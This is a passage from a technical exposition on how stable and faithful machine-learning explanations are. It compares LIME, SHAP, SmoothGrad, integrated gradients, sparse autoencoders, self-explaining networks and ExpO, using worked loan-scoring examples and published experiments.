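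Stability measures can also miss differences between the explanations for similar people whose data look different. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) fitted an EBM to the pneumonia data, in which normal heart rates appear as 0. In this model, heart rate contributes -0.04 at 0 and +0.22 between 38 and 125. Two future patients with a heart rate of 80 would therefore get contributions 0.26 apart if a nurse recorded it for only one of them. A test that compares nearby inputs wouldn't catch this, because 0 and 80 are far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest editing the curve so that the normal range has the same risk as 0.

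### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy for a gradient that changes too quickly is to average it over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for numerical features. C-LIME makes its altered copies by adding normally distributed noise to the input. Unlike LIME, it doesn't use intervals, weight the copies by distance or limit the number of features. The paper proves that with the same noise, C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation as the number of copies grows.

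They then give a limit on how fast that explanation can change. If the gradient's length is never more than G and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, their limit on the local Lipschitz estimate is

G / (2σ)

The noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs overlap heavily, so their averages are similar. Adding more noise increases the overlap. The limit on how much the averages can differ doesn't depend on the number of features.

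The constant in this formula is too small. In the max example, G is 10 and σ is 0.1, so the formula gives a limit of 50, but the table shows a ratio of 56 for SmoothGrad. The proof omits a factor of two when measuring the difference between two noise distributions. Correcting this and tightening another step gives a limit of about 0.8 × G/σ, or 80 in the example. The main conclusion still holds because doubling the noise still halves the limit.

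The limit also assumes an unlimited number of copies. With 100 copies in the max example, each number in the explanation has a standard error of about 0.5. Two runs on the same input would differ by about 0.56 per feature on average, as much as the exact explanations of the two inputs differ. A bank that used too few copies could give an applicant a different explanation each time it ran the software.

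SmoothGrad gains stability by describing a slightly different model. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the original model's average over the noise. The amount of noise determines which details of the original disappear. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows that a variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, can even contradict itself when the noise changes. This variant squares the gradients before averaging them. Take the function

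f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.02 × sin(100 × x2)

at a value of x2 where the wave is at its peak. The result for x1 is always 1. For x2, it is about 0.04 with noise of 0.001 and 2 with noise of 0.1. The first setting makes x1 look far more important, and the second makes x2 look twice as important. Someone who wanted to play down a feature could choose the noise accordingly.

### Smoothing the model

Explanations can also become more stable if the model itself is smooth. Khan and colleagues define an explanation method's *astuteness* as the probability that, for two data points within a chosen distance, the change in the explanation is at most λ times the change in the input. They then relate λ to L, the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input:

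| Method | How it scores a feature | Astuteness of 1 if λ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average change when the feature is added | 2√d × L |
| Removing one feature | Drop in the output without the feature | 2√d × L |
| RISE | Average output over random masks that keep the feature | √d × L |

The limit for SHAP follows from the definition of a SHAP value, which averages differences between an output with the feature and an output without it. When the input moves, each output changes by at most L times the distance moved, so each SHAP value changes by at most 2L times that distance. Across d features, the straight-line length of the combined change is at most 2L√d times the distance. In the max example, L is 10 and d is 2, so the limit is about 28, well above the ratio of 10 in the table.

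The model also has to be smooth on inputs with missing features, such as an applicant whose income has been replaced by zero. These inputs may not resemble anyone in the data, so testing the model on real applicants doesn't guarantee that it is smooth on them. Khan and colleagues give versions of their result for models that are smooth only with a certain probability. In their experiments, limiting a neural network's steepness made its explanations more stable.

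Limiting L isn't enough for gradient methods. The max function can't change by more than 10 per unit, but its gradient still reverses at the line x1 = x2. For part of the change in a variant of integrated gradients, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) derives the limit

(L + ½ × M × distance from the reference input) × change in the input

Here M is the most that the gradient can change per unit of change in the input. The max function has no finite M, so the formula gives no bound for it.

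Limits that use only L can be very loose for a particular model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) constructs a case that reaches a general limit of this kind exactly, so nobody can improve the limit for all models without further assumptions. Assuming additivity helps a great deal. If a model adds up nine features, each with a coefficient of 1, its L is 3 and Khan and colleagues' limit for SHAP is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. But each SHAP value is the feature minus its average, so the explanation changes by exactly as much as the input, a ratio of 1.

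## Experiments that change the input slightly

A bank can test whether its explanations are stable by changing an applicant's details slightly, checking that the score has hardly moved, and comparing the explanations before and after. Researchers have run many such tests on tables, photographs and text. The results depend on how they chose the changes and whether anything other than the input changed.

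### Seven explanation methods

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used LIME and SHAP to explain a linear classifier and a small neural network trained on the same artificial data, which had only two features. Neighbouring inputs got nearly the same explanation for the linear classifier, but some got very different explanations for the network, where LIME and SHAP also often disagreed. The data and the explanation methods were the same in both tests, so the difference in stability came from the model.

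They then added five methods designed for neural networks, including saliency maps and integrated gradients. Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network to the input, one layer at a time. Occlusion covers part of an image and records how much the score changes. For each input, a program searched over changes of up to 0.1 per feature for the one that gave the largest local Lipschitz estimate, the ratio defined in the previous section.

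The experiments on standard tabular datasets used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests. In the Boston house price data, the search found two nearly identical cases with considerably different explanations. But the search did not require the prediction to stay the same, and a random forest's predictions change in steps, so some of these differences may reflect a real jump in the model's output.

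The results for images are clearer because the predictions hardly changed. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to a handwritten digit, the network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. In a search over 100 digits, small changes to the input significantly affected the explanations from all seven methods, and LIME's were again the least stable. LIME explains an image with a few large patches, so replacing one patch with another changes a large part of the explanation.

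In their best-known example, a network gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph of a dog and 0.7307 for a version that most people could not tell apart from the original. The saliency maps for the two images looked very different. The pair came from a worst-case search that was too slow to repeat on a whole dataset of photographs, so it proves that such pairs exist but not that they are common.

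Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than methods based on gradients. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search tried only 40 changes for them, compared with 200 for the other methods, so it had less chance of finding instability in them.

### Random and chosen changes to photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested stability on a larger set of photographs, 512 images from the standard ImageNet collection that a neural network had classified correctly. They explained each classification with gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference image. In the main experiments, they changed each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see.

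As a baseline, they moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever explanation method they used. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%. The explanations therefore kept some of their content, but the list of top pixels was mostly different.

Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly affected small patches, so a person looking at the whole map might not have noticed much. The ranking of individual pixels can change a great deal while the brightest region stays on the same animal. An explanation that lists a few top features is therefore more likely to change than one that shows a general area.

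They then chose the changes deliberately, with the same limit of 8. They kept only altered images that the network still assigned to the original class, and its confidence did not change significantly. These changes disrupted the explanations far more than random ones did. In one example, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but all three explanations now highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to disrupt, but they changed too.

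Explanations were more stable on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, with only 3,072 colour values each. This fits the earlier argument about models with many inputs, but the two experiments also used different networks, so the number of inputs may not be the only reason.

#### Explanations that point to training examples

An explanation can also list the training examples that most affected a prediction. *Influence functions* estimate how much the error on a test image would change if a given training image had more or less weight during training. Ghorbani and colleagues applied them to a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images.

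Deliberately chosen changes of up to 8 to a test image left, on average, only two of its five most influential training images in the top five. The influences of the training images before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about 10 had a much milder effect, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

In one case, a slight change to a picture made the network more confident that it showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. A bank that explains a refusal by pointing to past borrowers could have the same problem, at least if it uses influence functions to choose them.

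### The model, the random sample and the reference point

Two explanations can differ because the model responded differently to the two inputs, because the explanation method used a different random sample, or because someone chose a different reference point. To find out which, a tester has to vary one of these and hold the others fixed. The photograph experiments mostly isolate the model's response, because gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use no random sampling and the reference image stayed the same.

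#### Random sampling in LIME

LIME draws a new set of altered copies of the input each time it runs. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out that it therefore fits a different linear model each time, so the coefficients for the same input can differ in size or even in sign.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested whether LIME's explanations vary between runs by running it 100 times on the same input. They created artificial data with eight features and six groups of cases, in which three features determined the outcome within each group. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on the data, picked one case from each group, and recorded the three features that LIME ranked highest in each run. These features could differ from run to run.

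LIME also tended to select the features that separate the groups and to miss those that mattered within a case's own group, an error that running LIME repeatedly would not fix. When Zhang and colleagues made LIME draw its copies ten times closer to the original for one of the cases, it found the right features in the random forest. The user chooses this distance, and the choice can change what LIME's explanation describes.

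Sampling noise was small in some of their other tests. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features for both: juvenile felonies, prior crimes, days in jail, race and age. For one news document, it selected the same three words in all 100 runs.

Near-ties can explain much of this variation. Suppose two features would have LIME coefficients of 0.50 and 0.48 if LIME could draw unlimited copies, and random sampling gives each coefficient an independent standard error of 0.05. LIME will rank them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With 100 times as many copies, the standard error falls to 0.005 and LIME gets the order wrong in about 0.2% of runs. If the coefficients were 0.50 and 0.20, it would almost never get the order wrong, even with the smaller sample.

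Sampling noise can also distort a stability score. Suppose two LIME explanations of the same applicant typically differ by 0.1. If a tester changes the applicant's details by 0.001 and runs LIME once before and once after, the change in the explanation will be about 100 times the change in the input, even if the model treats both versions alike. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention running LIME repeatedly on an unchanged input, so some of the instability they found in LIME may be sampling noise. A bank can check for this by running LIME more than once on the same applicant's unchanged details and comparing the explanations.

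LIME's explanations of a linear model vary little between runs if LIME works on the raw feature values, because each run recovers nearly the same coefficients. The noise comes from fitting a straight line to a curved function, where the best line depends on which points LIME samples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats variation between runs as estimation error, which ordinary statistical methods can measure and reduce. It separates this from cases where several incompatible explanations fit a model equally well. More sampling cannot resolve those cases or determine which reference point to use.

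#### The choice of reference point

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and many other methods measure a feature's effect relative to a reference input, such as a black image or an average applicant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) showed that most saliency methods are very sensitive to the choice of reference. Most also gave different results after simple transformations of the input.

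In the earlier loan example, changing the reference turned income from a point in the applicant's favour into a point against them. Recording the same data differently can cause this reversal by accident. Suppose one branch of the bank records income in thousands, another records how far income is above or below 50 thousand, and their formulas give each applicant the same score at both branches. A reference of zero then means no income at the first branch and an income of 50 thousand at the second.

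In a model with interactions, the reference point can also move the credit from one feature to another. Take the earlier lender whose score is max(10x1, 10x2), and an applicant at (0.50, 0.51), who scores 5.1. Integrated gradients give:

| Reference input | Score at the reference | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | -4.95 | 0.05 |

Each row correctly accounts for the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. With the reference (0, 0), x2 explains the whole difference. With (1, 0), x1 explains almost all of it, because the path from that reference to the applicant lies mostly in the region where only x1 affects the score.

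An additive model limits the effect of changing the reference, because the change shifts a feature's contribution by the same amount for every applicant. It can still change which reasons appear in a refusal letter, as the two CFPB methods showed, but not the difference between two applicants' contributions for that feature.

### Ordinary changes

Experiments that search for the worst change to an input test something different from those that average over random changes. A search can prove that an explanation method is not reliably stable by finding one bad case, but it can't show how often a typing error or a noisy sensor would have that effect. A search that finds no bad case may have missed one.

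An average shows what usually happens under one kind of change but can hide rare failures. In the max example, the largest change in the gradient within a radius of 0.01 was about eleven times the average. The average would be useful to a bank worried about data-entry errors, but the worst case would matter more if the bank suspected that someone might adjust an application to get a particular explanation.

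Averages also depend on which changes count as ordinary. Vascotto and colleagues tested explanations of neural networks on eight tabular datasets. They created 100 altered versions of each case, discarded those that changed the predicted class, and averaged the rank correlation between the original explanation and the explanations of the remaining versions. In one version of the test, they added random noise to numerical features and sometimes changed the values of categorical ones. In the other, they moved each case slightly towards a typical real case nearby.

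Random noise can produce combinations of values that never occur in practice, so the model has had no such examples to learn from. Vascotto and colleagues argue that explanations should be more stable under changes that resemble real data, and report that this holds for their measure. Testing only with random noise could therefore underestimate how stable the explanations are for real applicants.

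On the Adult income data, integrated gradients were on average the least stable of the three methods tested, behind DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. In the photograph experiments, they were the most stable. The ranking of methods therefore doesn't necessarily carry over from chosen changes in photographs to ordinary changes in tables. The Adult study left out LIME, SHAP and plain gradients because earlier work had found them unstable, so integrated gradients may still be more stable than those methods on the Adult data.

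#### A reliability score under noise

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* measures stability under several ordinary changes, including random noise, duplicated features and further training of the model. It converts the average change in an explanation into a score between 0 and 1:

reliability = 1 / (1 + average change)

Integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 images scored 0.992 under noise, 0.987 between stages of training, and 0.812 when the data contained redundant features. The result for noise seems to contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that random changes greatly altered the ranking of pixels.

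The two measures can easily give conflicting results, because a small change in many nearly equal numbers can reshuffle their order. The reliability score also depends on the scale of the attributions. If explanations change by 1 on average, the score is 0.5. Expressing the same explanations in units 100 times as large reduces the average change to 0.01 and raises the score to 0.99. Image attributions divide a prediction among thousands of values, so each one may be tiny. According to the paper, its image results are not directly comparable with those for tables and time series.

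The average change in integrated gradients under noise was almost exactly 1 on brain recordings, movement data and Norwegian electricity demand, which gives a score of about 0.50. SHAP scored between about 0.51 and 0.57 on the same data. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists a negative change for SHAP in another test, and a distance cannot be negative.

In one of the paper's tests, a constant explanation scored perfectly for stability over time, as it would on the earlier measures, but the features it selected explained none of the variance in the outcome. Gradient × input scored only 0.21 for stability, although its top features explained 87% of the variance.

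#### Replacing words with synonyms

Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount as pixels can, so researchers replace or rephrase them. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain three language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words with synonyms at a probability of 20% and measured how similar the explanations were among reviews with the same label. A similarity of 1 means two explanations give the words the same relative scores, and 0 means they are unrelated.

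For the model BERT, the average similarity on one test set fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after the replacements (p = 0.021). Across four sets of reviews, it fell by 10 to 14% for BERT and 9 to 10% for RoBERTa, a related model. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the similarity was below 0.02 even before the replacements.

This is weak evidence about stability, because the study compared different reviews with each other rather than comparing each review with its own paraphrase. One positive review may praise the acting and another the plot, so their explanations should differ. The fall in similarity might only mean that the replacements made the reviews less alike. A direct test would compare the explanations of each review before and after the replacements, matching each word with the one that replaced it.

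### Sparse autoencoders

Language models pose a further problem, because a list of words often says little about how the model interprets them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that describes a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned features. The internal state h is a long list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Google's model Gemma 2 2B, and the autoencoder approximates it as

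h ≈ b + a1 × d1 + a2 × d2 + a3 × d3 + ...

Each d is a fixed list of the same length as h, and each a is the current strength of one learned feature. There may be 16,384 features or more, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word. The features are not measured inputs like income or blood pressure, and researchers give them labels such as "biochemical extraction" by looking at the texts that activate them.

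The autoencoder's formula is less stable than an additive model with few terms, although it looks like one. In the loan model, changing an applicant's income affects only the income term. In the autoencoder, every strength depends on the whole internal state, which the language model computes from all the preceding words through many layers, so changing one word can change every term.

The rule that keeps the sum short can make the explanation change suddenly. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two strongest features and sets the others to zero. If three features have strengths of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, it keeps the first two. If a small change to the input makes them 5.00, 3.00 and 3.01, the second feature drops to zero and the third replaces it with a strength of 3.01. The sum still has two terms, but one has a different label.

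#### How many features survive a paraphrase

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested autoencoders for five small language models. In each sentence, they kept one word with many meanings fixed and changed the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the text. They then looked at the 20 strongest learned features at the fixed word.

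They report the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The table converts their averages over all layers of each model into roughly how many of the original 20 features remained.

| Language model | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 9 | 7 |
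| GPT-2 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

These are worst-case figures, not figures for a typical paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff recorded the internal states for a sentence's paraphrases, noted the range of each number, and then searched those ranges for the combination that changed the list of features most. Some combinations may not correspond to any real sentence, so a real paraphrase will often preserve more features than the table suggests. The search could also have missed combinations that preserve fewer.

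GPT-2's autoencoder did worst even though its feature strengths have no built-in jumps, so jumps can't be the main cause of its result. Ladner and Althoff also tested *transcoders*, which use a similar sum to imitate one part of each layer. Neither kind of network was consistently more stable. After one word was replaced with a synonym, GPT-2's transcoder kept about 18 features, many more than its autoencoder, but Gemma 2's kept about 15, fewer than its autoencoder.

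Some of the explanations may change because the language model's behavior changes. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. If the model treats two sentences differently, accurate explanations of them should probably differ too. A dictionary synonym can also have a different meaning in context, especially when the experiment replaces every content word.

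#### Typical results

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied the average case. For each learned feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten similar passages, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. For example, a feature that responds to watermelons should respond to new sentences about watermelons.

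The average rate was between 92% and 94% in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 learned features, and between 85% and 87% in those with about a million. Some features with clear labels did much worse. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth.

Flaws in the new passages probably don't explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from that feature's original examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the feature. The averages may be too favorable, because the study excluded features that were rare or that often failed on shortened versions of their original examples. This removed about half of the features in the autoencoders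 with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

A list of active features can be unstable even when the average survival rate is high. Suppose each of 20 features has an 86% chance of surviving a rewording, independently of the others. About 17 will survive on average, but there is only a 5% chance that all 20 will. Checking whether one particular feature is active will therefore usually give the same answer after a rewording, even though the whole list will nearly always be slightly different.

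Tian and colleagues also found that, among autoencoders with the same total number of features, those with more active features per word had higher average rates. The sparser autoencoders were therefore less stable. One possible reason is a known problem called *feature absorption*. If an autoencoder has learned a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, using both on a sentence about algebra adds a term. Training for sparsity favors using only the algebra feature, so the mathematics feature doesn't activate even though the sentence is about mathematics.

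## Whether explanations should be stable, and ways to make them so

If a bank's model treats two similar applicants differently, it would be a mistake for the bank to make their explanations agree. Researchers disagree about how stable explanations should be, and most ways to make them more stable either make them less faithful to the model or require a different model.

### Arguments for and against

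Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for wanting stability. An explanation meant to be valid around an input should stay roughly the same for nearby inputs. And if people use the explanation to predict what the model will do on those inputs, it has to hold for them.

For the lender whose score is max(10x1, 10x2), the gradient for an applicant at (0.50, 0.51) is (0, 10), which suggests that lowering x2 by 0.1 would lower the score by 1.0. The score would fall by only 0.1, from 5.1 to 5.0, because x1 would then be the larger warning sign. The gradient is correct at that exact point but is bad advice for the applicant.

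A decision tree is the standard counterexample to the idea that explanations should always be stable. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a tree that first checks whether the second feature is above or below 3. If two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, the tree sends them down different branches, which may use completely different features. If one branch uses only income and the other only debt, the correct explanations have nothing in common. A stable explanation that gave half the credit to each feature would describe a calculation the tree never performs.

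Both applicants would learn more from being told about the split, for example that a slightly higher value would have made the model use debt instead of income. A list of attributions can't show this, but CALM's plots do, because they mark the points where a feature switches to another curve.

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that we should demand stable scores only when the model is stable. It also suggests that scores are unstable mainly when neighbouring inputs differ by whole words or masked pixels. That can't be the full explanation, because Ghorbani and colleagues disrupted saliency maps by slightly changing colour values. They still regard the maps as correct, because they attribute the fragility to the network.

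Requiring too much stability can hide real changes. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that limiting the local Lipschitz estimate makes an explanation insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that greatly change the prediction. In the extreme case, an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but gives no information about the model.

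The constant explanation is also a problem for a single quality score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures stability and faithfulness separately and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, a constant explanation that scores 1 for stability and 0.2 for faithfulness ties with an explanation that scores 0.6 on both. Requiring a minimum score for each would avoid this.

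*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that stable explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. This may be true of explanations that already depend closely on the model, but the constant explanation shows that stability alone isn't evidence of faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues make the more modest case that explanations are easier to understand when they vary slowly, whether or not they are correct.

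#### What the explanation is for

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether explanations should be stable depends on their purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters in some images but not others. Someone debugging the classifier needs an exact account of what affected the output, including the noise, but someone trying to understand both the classifier and the thing it models needs to know what the classifier uses consistently. For that purpose, they think the explanation may need to be even more stable than the model.

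This answer is sensible, and it means one applicant may need two explanations. The reasons in an American refusal letter must be factors the lender scored, so the letter should follow the model even where the model changes abruptly. Advice on how to get approved next time must stay valid after the applicant's details change. A bank that gives the second kind of explanation should say that it describes the model's behaviour for similar applicants, because it may not match the calculation for this one.

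### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad makes a gradient more stable by averaging it over noisy copies of the input. To find out what this does to faithfulness, we need a way to measure it. Yeh and colleagues change the input by a random amount I, use the explanation φ to predict how much the output will change, and average the squared error:

infidelity = average of (I1φ1 + I2φ2 + ... + Idφd - (f(x) - f(x - I)))²

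The tester chooses the size of the random changes, and this choice can affect which explanation scores best. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the lender's score, using normally distributed changes with the standard deviations listed. Each figure is an explanation's infidelity as a percentage of the infidelity of an explanation that assigns zero to both features.

| | Changes of 0.001 at (0.50, 0.51) | Changes of 0.1 at (0.50, 0.51) | Changes of 0.1 at (0.10, 0.90) |
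|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 0% |
| Constant explanation (5, 5) | 50% | 47% | 50% |

For tiny changes at the first input, the gradient is perfect and SmoothGrad is much worse. For changes of 0.1, the gradient is barely better than an explanation of all zeros, and SmoothGrad has half the gradient's error. The constant explanation does as well as SmoothGrad for these larger changes at the first input, but it fails at (0.10, 0.90), where x2 is clearly the larger warning sign and SmoothGrad attributes everything to x2.

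This choice may partly explain why some published results seem to conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improved both stability and fidelity. Chen and colleagues explain that this is possible because, when an explanation varies much more than the model does, part of that variation must be error, and averaging removes some of it. Sarpong and Commey note that the guarantee behind this result holds only under certain conditions. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a different smoothing method and found that it slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures, but greatly increased it on new measures designed to account for noise.

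*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) is less favourable to smoothing, because a smoothed explanation describes a simpler substitute for the network and so loses some faithfulness. The paper instead proposes changing the network so that it relies less on fine detail, which makes its gradient simpler without any averaging afterwards.

LIME also averages in a sense, since it fits one linear model to many altered copies of an input. In a comparison on tabular data, *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) found that, among methods that score features, LIME was the most stable and SHAP the most faithful. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the opposite for LIME with images, where it was the least stable. The result for SHAP is hard to interpret because the test counted a method as faithful if similar predictions got similar explanations. Two applicants can have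 the same score for different reasons, such as debt for one and missed payments for the other, and a method that correctly explained both would be rated less faithful.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their self-explaining networks to give stable explanations. Each prediction is a sum of k terms:

f(x) = θ1(x)h1(x) + θ2(x)h2(x) + ... + θk(x)hk(x)

Each h is a concept, and each θ is that concept's coefficient for this input, computed by a neural network. The explanation is the list of concepts and coefficients. For tabular data, the concepts are the original features. For images, a second network learns a small number of concepts from which it must be able to reconstruct the image. People can work out what a concept means by looking at the training images in which it is strongest. In a model of handwritten digits, for example, one concept seemed to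 stand for the diagonal strokes that are common in 7s.

In a linear model, the coefficients are also the gradient. During training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalize the difference between the model's actual gradient and the gradient it would have if the coefficients were fixed:

λ × ‖∇f(x) - (θ1(x)∇h1(x) + ... + θk(x)∇hk(x))‖

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By the product rule, the expression inside the bars equals

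h1(x)∇θ1(x) + ... + hk(x)∇θk(x)

This is zero if the coefficients don't change near x.

The penalty can also be zero when the explanation is unstable. A self-explaining model could reproduce the max lender exactly by using the coefficients (10, 0) when x1 is larger and (0, 10) when x2 is larger. The coefficients equal the gradient on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so there is no penalty, but the explanation still reverses at the line. A neural network's coefficients can't jump, but they can change within a very narrow band, which adds little to the average penalty. Stability therefore has to be tested even in a model trained this way.

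#### Stability and accuracy

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did test it, by searching for nearby inputs with the largest value of

‖θ(x) - θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) - h(x′)‖

They compared the result with the local Lipschitz estimates of LIME, SHAP, occlusion and four gradient-based methods on several datasets. Their model was consistently and substantially more stable. The result is more convincing because the search probably tested their own model more strictly: it could follow that model's gradient, while the searches on the other methods had only 40 or 200 tries. For images with learned concepts, however, the ratio divides by a distance between concepts instead of between images, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

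The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest, or from 89 errors in 10,000 images to about 130. On data from the COMPAS tool, the self-explaining model reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The labels were COMPAS's own risk scores, so this test measured how well the models reproduced those scores, not how well they predicted crime. It also shows only that the model beat a linear one, and a comparison with an unrestricted neural network would better show how much accuracy the design gives up.

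A moderate penalty often improved accuracy, perhaps by preventing overfitting, but increasing it further eventually made the models less accurate. The penalty also made some explanations more consistent. For two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in recorded race, the model gave similar explanations only when trained with the penalty.

### Training a model to be easier to explain

A less favourable result comes from Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. They developed ExpO, short for "explanation-based optimization", which trains an ordinary neural network so that methods like LIME can explain it well. The version they mainly tested adds a penalty for each training example:

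1. Choose random points near the example and record the network's predictions for them.
2. Fit a linear model to these predictions.
3. Add the linear model's average squared error to the training loss, multiplied by a chosen weight.

This penalty would apply to the sudden reversal in the max lender, because no straight line fits the score well on both sides of x1 = x2.

On breast cancer data, the self-explaining network was right 92% of the time and an ExpO network 99%. Plumb and colleagues conclude that the self-explaining design seriously reduced accuracy. This was one small dataset, and the self-explaining network's accuracy had a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the gap could easily be a few points smaller or larger. The result still casts doubt on the idea that the design barely reduces accuracy.

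They also strengthened ExpO's penalty until the ExpO network's accuracy fell to 92% as well. LIME's explanations of that network were then more faithful and more stable than its explanations of the self-explaining network. But the self-explaining network produces its own explanations without LIME. Their squared error was about 100 times smaller than that of LIME's explanations of the ExpO network, but they were about 90 times less stable. Which model is easier to explain therefore depends on whether faithfulness or stability matters more.

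On seven regression datasets, ExpO improved most measures of faithfulness and stability by at least a quarter over ordinary networks, and often by more than half, with similar or slightly better accuracy. When the networks predicted the release years of songs, ExpO cut LIME's error in explaining them by about 75% and its instability by about 95%. ExpO could also make explanations shorter. For one house, LIME's rounded coefficients were nonzero for all 11 features shown for the ordinary network, but for only seven for the ExpO network.

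#### A test with users

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time, and saw a new explanation after each step. They did this for an ordinary network and an ExpO network shown side by side. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about houses.

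The researchers excluded six of the 60 participants, who had needed extremely many steps in at least one round. The remaining 54 took an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. Some people liked the ordinary network because it let them reach the target quickly, probably when its price happened to jump there.

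This is better evidence than a survey of preferences, because the task resembles that of a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. But it can't show how much stability mattered, because ExpO also made the explanations more faithful. A real applicant would also know the names of the features and might be unable to change some of them.

#### Smoother models

Training can also aim at stability directly. In another version of ExpO, Plumb and colleagues penalized changes in the network's output near each training image. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at 99%, while the instability of the saliency maps fell from 6.94 to 0.0008. Part of this drop may come from smaller gradients. The measure squares the change in the gradient, so shrinking the gradient 93 times would produce the same drop even if the maps looked identical after rescaling. But the maps did look better, because they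 focused on the presence or absence of particular pen strokes.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) offers both kinds of remedy. One is a training penalty that makes the network's surface smoother. The other, for networks that are already trained, is a version of SmoothGrad that uses a different kind of noise. This version was more stable than ordinary SmoothGrad on some measures and less stable on others.

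*Adversarial training* is a related technique that trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), it often makes image features easier for people to interpret, but it can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a method that works on photographs will help with loan records.

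Apart from the modified SmoothGrad, these methods require retraining, which a bank may be unable to do with a model it has bought. They can also prevent a model's output from changing abruptly when it should. If the law sets a minimum age of 18 for borrowers, a model whose output must change gradually with age can't apply the rule exactly.

### Certified explanations

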